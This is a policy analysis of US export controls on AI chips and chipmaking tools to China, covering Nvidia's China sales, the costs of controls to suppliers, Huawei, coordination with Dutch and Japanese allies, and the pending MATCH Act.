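Nvidia has grown so fast that data-centre chip sales to China now matter little to its results. In August 2026 it forecast revenue of $108 billion for the next quarter, assuming no such sales. It beat that forecast by $5.4 billion, not counting $2.4 billion in revenue from China. Nvidia again assumed no such sales in its forecast for the quarter to January 2027, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

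The licensed sales were also subject to a 25 per cent tariff, which exists only because the executive branch decides export controls. If officials collected it on the full sale price, it came to about $600 million of the $2.4 billion in sales.

### What investors thought a control would cost

The best study of the wider industry is *The Cost of Export Controls on Firms*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Crosignani, Han and colleagues measured how American suppliers' share prices moved when the government announced that it was putting their Chinese customers on the Commerce Department's export control lists.

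Suppliers' shares had an average "abnormal" return of −2.5 per cent over the 20 days after a control, according to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog. The drop reduced their market value by $130 billion. An abnormal return is the difference between a share's actual return and an estimate of what it would have been without the control. The New York Fed study made this estimate using a standard model with five factors: the whole stock market, and the usual differences in return between companies of different size, price, profitability and rate of investment. If the model predicts a rise of 1 per cent and the share falls by 1.5 per cent, the abnormal return is −2.5 per cent.

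Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, puts the average supplier's loss at $857 million. Together, the figures imply about 150 suppliers averaging some $34 billion in value, so the estimates mostly describe large companies.

The suppliers stopped selling to the listed customers, as the government intended. Over the next three years, they did not replace those customers with new ones at home or in friendly countries, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing fell. In an earlier version of the study, Crosignani and the same colleagues also found that suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers the government had not listed. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report that suppliers were cautious partly because they worried a legal buyer might pass the technology to a listed one. Clearer rules, which either branch could write, might prevent some of that extra loss.

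CSIS's *Collateral Damage* reaches similar conclusions about lost revenue, but it draws on the same study and so adds little independent support.

The New York Fed's estimates are weak evidence about which branch should decide, because the Commerce Department made the listings in the study and there is no statutory control to compare them with. Investors were also pricing both the loss of a customer and how long they expected it to last. Because Commerce often keeps companies on its lists for years, the estimates are a better guide to a lasting ban than to a brief control like the H20's, which officials reversed after 96 days.

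It would also be hard to repeat the study for Nvidia now. *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him* (Occhino, 2026) reported that Nvidia's shares rose by more than 30 per cent on 23 November 2026, when the board reinstated Huang. The rise added nearly $1 trillion in value in one day, more than seven times the loss in the New York Fed study. When news about one executive can move the price that far, a 2.5 per cent effect from a licensing rule would be difficult to detect.

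### A ban compared with an uncertain licence

Supporters of legislation sometimes argue that a statute would at least give companies certainty. To see what that certainty is worth to a seller, suppose a company can spend $1 billion making chips that only Chinese customers want, and sell them for $3 billion. It makes $2 billion if it keeps its licence and loses $1 billion if officials withdraw the licence before the sale. If the chance of keeping the licence is *p*, the expected profit in billions of dollars is 3*p* − 1.

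The company should make the chips if *p* is above one third. At even odds it can expect $0.5 billion, a quarter of what a secure licence would bring. Under a ban it earns nothing. A company that knows the odds can expect to do at least as well with an uncertain licence as with a ban, because it can always decide not to make the chips. Certainty helps the company only if it is certain that it may sell. The pending bills offer little such certainty, apart from the exemption for approved American companies shipping chips to their own data centres abroad.

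In the example, the company knows the odds and its customers wait for it. Neither was true in April 2025. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in about ten weeks and had more in production when the government's letter arrived. After the reversal, its customers bought almost nothing. A Chinese developer that cannot count on American chips has good reason to rewrite its software for Huawei's, and a restored licence is then worth less to Nvidia. Pressure from Beijing and local competition also reduced H20 sales, so the American reversal cannot explain the whole fall.

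Sudden rule changes cost chip makers more when they order far ahead, and Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter of 2026. A bill that Congress debates for months would give Nvidia time to cut its orders or sell its stock. It would also give Chinese buyers time to stockpile, which is why BIS refused to delay its 2022 rule. Part of the $4.5 billion write-down was therefore the cost of an effective control, because China did not get the chips that Nvidia wrote off.

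An 18-month statutory ban on Blackwell-class chips would cost Nvidia no current sales, because BIS already reviews those licences with a presumption of denial. Nvidia would lose the chance that the president might change that policy. Huang has valued the Chinese AI market at about $50 billion a year, or $75 billion over 18 months, which is nearly a tenth of Nvidia's revenue at the forecast rate. If Blackwells sold at the pace of Nvidia's best quarter for H200s, they would bring in $14.4 billion over the same period, less than 2 per cent of revenue. Blackwells are more powerful than H200s and would probably sell better, but Beijing has been turning away chips that Washington allows, so the lower figure seems more realistic unless that changes.

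Commerce could keep refusing licences after the ban ended, so Nvidia still couldn't plan on selling in the nineteenth month. Cancelling existing H200 licences would affect Nvidia sooner, though less than it would have before Nvidia stopped shipping.

For comparison, the satellite makers' reported losses from 2003 to 2006 equalled about 17 per cent of their foreign sales. They had no boom at home to absorb the satellites that foreigners stopped buying. Nvidia's customers outside China have been short of supply, so it can sell them the H200s it cannot sell in China. The H20 is harder to sell elsewhere because Nvidia designed it for China.

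### What companies asked for

Nvidia fought the GAIN AI Act, which proposed giving American buyers priority for chips. In November 2025, while the provision was still under negotiation, Nvidia told investors that supply was tight and that cloud companies had sold out of capacity. A priority rule restricts a seller most when chips are scarce, because the seller can no longer choose between buyers.

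Nvidia had softened its public position by December 2026. In written testimony to the Senate, Huang said that "the U.S. government sets policy" and that Nvidia's responsibility was to comply fully. He took no side on the pending bills. One of the principles he listed was that America should get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country. That is close to the aim of the bill Nvidia fought a year earlier, though his principle is not binding. Nvidia had been less accommodating that September, when it lobbied against the chip provisions.

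Nvidia had reason to prefer a system in which the president decides. Huang's lobbying for the H200 succeeded despite frustration among national security officials, which the *Financial Times* reported and Occhino recounts. Nvidia also gave $25 million to Trump's White House ballroom project. Nobody has shown that the gift affected a licence, but a company can build ties with one decision-maker more easily than with two chambers of Congress. The same system also leaves Nvidia exposed if the president changes his mind, as happened with the H20.

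Anthropic wants much tighter controls. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in July 2026 that "we should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China". He warns that the chips could speed up Chinese AI development. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers and buys AI chips in very large quantities, so a ban would hold back its rivals and might shorten its own wait for hardware. Microsoft and Amazon, which supported the GAIN AI Act in late 2025, had a similar interest as large buyers.

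The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, singled out six provisions for support in its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). They included procurement reform, cybersecurity and an extension of the Export-Import Bank, but none concerned chip exports. The Chamber represents both buyers and sellers of chips, so its members' interests in the chip bills conflict.

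### Do lost sales help Huawei?

Huang's main argument against tighter limits is that they help China's own chip makers. He told House members on 1 December that shutting out American suppliers could give Huawei a protected market in which to build its scale, technology and standards. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G," he said, referring to the mobile networks in which Huawei became a leading supplier. The mechanism is plausible because sales fund research and factories, and each developer that adapts its software to Huawei's chips makes them more attractive to other developers.

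CEPA, a Washington think tank, cites research linking American dual-use controls between 2007 and 2019 to more high-quality innovation by Chinese manufacturers. Chinese companies affected by a tightening in 2007 later raised their research spending by about 49 per cent. But their imports of the controlled goods from all countries fell by about 55 per cent, so other foreign suppliers did not make up for the lost American ones. More research spending is also not enough to produce a competitive AI chip, which needs advanced manufacturing machines and fast memory that China has trouble obtaining.

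Huawei does not publish its output, so how much it can produce is uncertain. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House subcommittee that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September, press reports said Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of one model, the 910C, in 2026, roughly double that model's 2025 output. That would imply about 300,000 910Cs in 2025, 50% more than Kessler's maximum for all of Huawei's AI chips. Kessler had an interest in a low figure, which suggested that the controls were working, while Huawei and its suppliers had an interest in a high one.

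Even the higher figure is small compared with the American supply. The 910C is somewhat slower than an H200, so the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong had more theoretical computing power than all the 910Cs Huawei reportedly planned to make in 2026.

The effect of selling those H200s depends on whether Huawei is short of customers or short of chips. If Huawei can already sell everything it makes, H200 sales would give Chinese developers more computing power without taking much revenue from Huawei. If Chinese buyers would choose H200s over Huawei's chips, the sales would slow Huawei down, as Huang argues. Demand for computing in China is growing, which points to a shortage of chips for now. Yet Beijing blocked the imports to encourage domestic suppliers, so Chinese officials evidently believe that H200s would take business from those suppliers, now or in a few years.

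Beijing's import limits support Huang's account of how the market works but weaken his case for changing American policy. Huawei keeps much of its protected market whether or not Washington issues licences. American controls may have pushed Beijing towards the import limits, but lifting the controls now would not necessarily reverse them.

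## How each branch works with allied governments

Huawei's output depends partly on machines from the Netherlands and Japan, and the Commerce Department cannot license a Dutch company's exports as easily as it licenses Nvidia's. American officials can try to persuade the two governments to write matching rules, or they can claim that American law covers the machines. Presidents have done both since 2022. The MATCH Act, one of the three bills in the defence package, would have Congress order the executive to try persuasion first, then impose American rules on any ally that had not agreed by a deadline.

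### What allies make

Chip factories use lithography machines to print circuits on silicon with light, and shorter wavelengths print finer lines. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest lines, and it has never shipped one to China. It also dominates the market for older deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which put water between the lens and the silicon to sharpen the image. A factory with only immersion machines can still make fairly advanced chips by printing each layer in several passes, but at a higher cost and with more defects. In Japan, Nikon and Canon also make lithography machines, and Tokyo Electron makes tools that deposit and etch layers of material.

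Other allies matter at later stages. Factories in Taiwan make Nvidia's AI chips, and the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make much of the fast memory that goes with them. Chinese companies also rent chips in data centres in Malaysia and Singapore. Without those governments' cooperation, American inspectors have few ways to see what happens there.

### How the Wassenaar Arrangement works

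Governments agree on most dual-use controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its 42 members include the United States, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Russia, but not China or Taiwan. Members negotiate common lists of arms and dual-use items, and each writes the lists into its own law and decides its own licences. During the Cold War, members of an earlier body called CoCom could block one another's sales to the Soviet bloc, but Wassenaar members have no such power.

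Adding an item to the lists takes consensus, so a single government can block it. Western governments complain that Russia has blocked most of the additions they wanted since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Even without Russia, the other 41 governments would take a long time to agree on the details of a new chip-making tool.

Smaller groups of governments now write similar national rules at about the same time. In September 2024, for example, Commerce put new controls on quantum computers and some chip-making tools, and waived the licence requirement for exports to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. This method is faster, but each government has to find the authority in its own law. The Dutch government has controlled chip-making tools through its own regulation since 2023, and EU law lets member states do so on grounds of public security. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* therefore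 goes too far in arguing that the Netherlands and Japan cannot control items outside the Wassenaar lists. Its argument that both governments prefer to act with others is better supported.

### How long allies took to follow

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted the sale of chip-making tools to advanced Chinese factories and barred Americans from servicing tools there. American suppliers lost business immediately, while ASML and Tokyo Electron could keep selling to those factories. In late January 2023 American, Japanese and Dutch officials reached an understanding in Washington that all three countries would restrict such tools. They published no text, so outsiders can't check what each side promised.

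| American action | Allied action | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022: limits on tools for advanced Chinese factories | Japan requires licences for 23 types of tool from 23 July 2023 | 289 days |
| The same | The Netherlands requires licences for newer immersion machines from 1 September 2023 | 329 days |
| 17 October 2023: limits on two older ASML machines, the 1970i and 1980i | The Netherlands requires licences for both from 7 September 2024 | 326 days |
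| 2 December 2024: limits on more tools and companies | The Netherlands requires licences for some measuring and inspection tools from 1 April 2025 | 120 days |
| October 2022: ban on Americans servicing tools at advanced Chinese factories | No matching Dutch or Japanese ban by December 2026 | 50 months so far |

Allies took between four and eleven months to follow the US in restricting sales, and Chinese buyers kept buying in the meantime. ASML reported that China's share of its machine sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023.

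The dispute over servicing has lasted much longer. Chipmaking machines need constant calibration and new parts, and ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' factories. According to Fortune (2024), the Biden administration sent a delegation to the Netherlands in April 2024, including Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, to press the Dutch to stop ASML from servicing some machines in China. More than two years later, ChinaTalk found that the Netherlands and Japan still allowed servicing, even of machines whose sale they would now restrict. Servicing in China brings some companies as much as a quarter of their income, and their American competitors have had to give up that business.

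American pressure, as well as persuasion, gave the Dutch a reason to follow, and it worked partly because the executive could offer to withdraw it. In its October 2023 rule, BIS claimed control over the 1970i and 1980i if they contained any American parts and were going to an advanced Chinese factory, but it exempted machines from a country that controlled them itself. When the Dutch government added the two machines to its own list, which Reuters described as aligning with the American limits, ASML could apply for licences in The Hague instead of Washington. Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment* describes the April 2025 change in the same way.

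### The foreign direct product rule

Officials can also act without an ally's agreement. The foreign direct product rule can apply to a foreign product if American technology, software or machinery played a direct part in making it, as with a chip from a Taiwanese factory that uses American etching tools. If BIS has listed the combination of that product and its recipient or destination, the seller needs an American licence, even if the product has never been in the United States.

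BIS extended the rule to Huawei's suppliers in 2020, and Taiwan's TSMC, which made Huawei's best chips, stopped supplying the company that September. BIS used the same approach for AI chips in 2022. In December 2024 it extended the approach to chip-making tools but exempted Japan, the Netherlands and about thirty other countries. A company that ignores any of these rules could lose access to American technology, pay fines or have its assets seized.

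The rule is quick to use but angers allied governments. ChinaTalk describes the Soviet gas pipeline dispute of 1982, when Ronald Reagan ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to continue, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. He had acted on his own authority, so allies have good reason to worry about extraterritorial rules from either branch. Companies can also respond by removing American parts, as European satellite makers did with ITAR-free products. Replacing the American technology in a lithography machine would be much harder.

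ChinaTalk argues that the comparison with 1982 is weak because Washington has negotiated over chip tools for years, and the Dutch and Japanese governments have quietly accepted the American rule as a way to stop smuggling through other countries. Their main loss would also be commercial, whereas in 1982 European leaders regarded the pipeline as vital to their energy supply. These distinctions are fair, but it is easier for a government to tolerate American enforcement in another country than against its own largest company.

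### Tiers and Gulf deals

Allied governments also objected to the diffusion rule of January 2025, even though Biden's officials meant it partly as a reward for close partners. The 18 countries with almost unlimited access to chips included only ten of the EU's 27 members. Poland and Portugal, both in NATO, had quotas, as did Israel and Switzerland. The day the rule came out, two European commissioners protested that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Quotas for only some EU countries also fitted badly with a single market in which companies can build a data centre in one country and serve customers in another.

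The Trump administration replaced the tiers with individual deals. It announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May 2025, the day Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia. That week he announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Press reports described a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42. In November 2025 Commerce authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips or their equivalent.

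The Gulf governments received an offer suited to them, and Washington obtained promises of investment and security. The executive could release the chips in stages, and its first authorisation for G42 was for about a third of the 100,000 chips a year that the press had reported. A statute with fixed country groups could not have done this. But governments that had accepted strict limits saw others obtain chips by promising money, and nothing in the arrangement binds the next president. The AI OVERWATCH Act would leave deals like these to the executive, because its review covers only China and other countries of concern.

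### Deadlines in the MATCH Act

Republican Senator Pete Ricketts introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) on 13 April with one other Republican and two Democrats, including Minority Leader Chuck Schumer. The Commerce and State Departments would have 60 days to list the chip-making equipment that China cannot make well enough for itself, and the Chinese factories to cut off. They would start talks with allies immediately. By day 150 they would have to certify, for each supplier country, either that it had adopted equivalent controls or that diplomacy had failed and further delay would harm American security. In the second case, Commerce would have to extend American controls to that country's equipment.

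The extension would cover foreign products with any American content, and products containing chips that American technology or tools presumably helped to make, which include almost any modern machine. But the bill exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China from the countrywide ban, which would protect those of Samsung and SK Hynix.

The House bill began with similar terms, but its sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, softened them before the committee vote. U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) contains his version:

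| | Senate bill | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 240 days |
| One possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Servicing at listed Chinese factories | Licence required, with a policy of refusal | Licence required |
| Expiry | None | Five years |

Freifeld reported for Reuters that the earlier version had alarmed the industry, and that the substitute also dropped countrywide limits on cryogenic etching tools, which Lam Research and Tokyo Electron make. The change on servicing is ambiguous. Officials would have to certify each year that allied and American servicing licences faced "the same standard". Because the previous item in the list concerns a presumption of denial, a strict administration could read that presumption into servicing too.

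Press accounts in December 2026 still described a 150-day deadline, and leaders had not released the defence bill's text. Only one of the earlier Dutch and Japanese sales rules, that of April 2025, took effect within 150 days of the American action. The 240 days allowed under the Senate's extension would not have been long enough for any of the others, though the House's maximum of 300 days would also have been long enough for Japan's 2023 rules. The bills would require more than those rules did, so most allies would probably miss the deadline even if they wanted to comply.

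The statute would put pressure on an administration to decide, but one that did not want to confront an ally could still delay. Neither text sets a date by which Commerce must extend its rules after allies miss the deadline. Under the Senate bill, officials who thought talks were going well could not honestly certify either that the ally had complied or that diplomacy had failed.

### What ASML and China would lose

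Estimates of ASML's exposure depend on what they count. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives China's share of ASML's 2025 revenue as 33 per cent, while CSIS gives 27 per cent. The higher figure probably counts only machine sales. More recent reports put the share at about a fifth. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full servicing ban could reduce revenue by 14 to 15 per cent, or €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion at the 2025 level. JPMorgan estimates a smaller loss, 10 per cent of expected 2028 revenue, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026).

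China's memory chip makers, CXMT and YMTC, have already stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, so a new ban on sales would take a long time to affect them. Restricting servicing would be more effective. IO+ reports that more than 300 ASML systems operate in China and that their output would get worse within 12 to 18 months without maintenance. The House substitute kept the sales ban but softened the servicing provision, which was likely to have the quickest effect.

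Even a full servicing ban might not stop China's chip factories. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire many of their field engineers in China, and Chinese companies could employ them if the foreign suppliers left. Parts would be harder to replace than engineers. The lasers in a DUV machine wear out, and the main suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Japan's Gigaphoton. A Chinese company, RSLaser, might fill some of the gap, but ChinaTalk concludes that nobody knows how well. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) quotes Brian Mast's prediction that China would be unable to make its own chips "for years to come", which is more confident than this evidence allows.

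### Dutch, Japanese and Chinese reactions

The Dutch objection is mainly about who decides. In written answers to the Dutch parliament, foreign trade minister Sjoerdsma said that he shared his partners' security concerns but opposed the bill's extraterritorial reach (*Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma*, 2026). He said that under EU law, export controls do not single out countries, and officials judge each application on its merits. A Dutch minister could hardly announce a policy of refusing all exports to China, but he could refuse the same applications one by one, and both bills accept policies with "the same practical effect".

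Objections sharpened as the defence bill approached. Sjoerdsma told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) from People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet with an interest in publicising the quarrel. EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič also said that allies should agree on controls through consultation.

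Japan has as much reason to object, because Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon would face the same limits. CSIS warns that both countries would need time-consuming legislative work to adopt the controls, and that Trump's comments about Japan have made cooperation harder to justify to voters there. Sjoerdsma said his government was discussing the bill with other countries but kept those talks confidential.

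The Next Web's *The US wants to cut off China's chip equipment* reported that China's commerce ministry warned in April that American chip legislation would "severely disrupt" global supply chains. China has also issued a decree against foreign laws with extraterritorial reach that lets it list foreign companies that help carry them out. ASML could then face American penalties for servicing a Chinese factory and Chinese penalties for refusing.

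An executive decision can expose an ally in the same way. The day after BIS released its affiliates rule in September 2025, the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch chip maker with a Chinese owner on the Entity List. CSIS attributes this partly to American pressure related to the rule. China then restricted Nexperia's exports, and the shortage shut down Honda factories in Mexico. The United States suspended the affiliates rule within weeks as part of its truce with China, after the Dutch had already faced retaliation for acting.

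### Credibility and room to negotiate

Supporters of a statute argue that it would make American demands credible. A president could not trade away a control written into law or quietly let it lapse. An ally has little reason to restrict its best company if the next trade deal might remove the American rule. The affiliates rule and the H200 decision make this worry reasonable, and IO+ reports European complaints that Washington targets ASML's machines while Nvidia sells chips to China. ChinaTalk reports that the Trump administration has made no substantive update to chip and chip-tool controls since December 2024.

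A statute might also protect negotiators from pressure by China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thanked Congress for an earlier bill because it let him tell his Chinese counterparts "I'm happy to refer things to the Hill". ChinaTalk cites two older laws, but they are less reassuring than it suggests. The Jackson-Vanik amendment of 1974 denied normal tariffs to communist countries that restricted emigration. ChinaTalk considers the Soviet reaction minimal, but Moscow rejected its 1972 trade agreement with the United States in January 1975 because of the new conditions. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 committed the United States to providing Taiwan with defensive arms, yet in 1982 Reagan promised Beijing that he would gradually reduce the sales.

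The White House can look evasive to allies when it attributes export controls to Congress. When EU officials complained about the MATCH Act, it replied only that the bill was Congress's initiative, a senior European official said, according to 葉. Sjoerdsma had to lobby both branches when he visited Washington in June, and told Bloomberg it was "exceptional" for him to take his concerns to Congress, according to The Star's *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs* (2026).

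CSIS argues the opposite, that a mandate would leave the administration less room to negotiate and make allies feel coerced. The executive could still offer tariff relief, investment or intelligence under the MATCH Act, and the Senate bill encourages "positive incentives". But the concern is justified on one point, because the executive could not promise to exempt an ally that agreed to only some of its demands. If the Dutch government agreed to end servicing for SMIC, China's largest chip maker, but not for the memory companies, Commerce would still have to extend American controls to Dutch equipment.

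The US is also short of negotiators. CSIS reports that BIS has restricted travel to Wassenaar meetings, cut contact between its staff and foreign governments, and lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier agreements. A 150-day deadline would do little to replace those experts. Congress could fund their posts, which would probably make the deadline more effective.

The Jackson-Vanik amendment is one model for combining a firm demand with something to offer in return. Congress let presidents waive the restriction one year at a time, as they did for China from 1980 onwards, but could vote against a waiver. The MATCH Act allows only one extension, of 60 or 90 days. A renewable waiver for an ally making measurable progress would give its government a reason to start meeting the demand, though a president who wanted to avoid the dispute could keep renewing it.

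The bill may still change. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, said in December that it was too broad and might be delayed until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Sjoerdsma was due to return to Washington on 9 and 10 December to argue against it.
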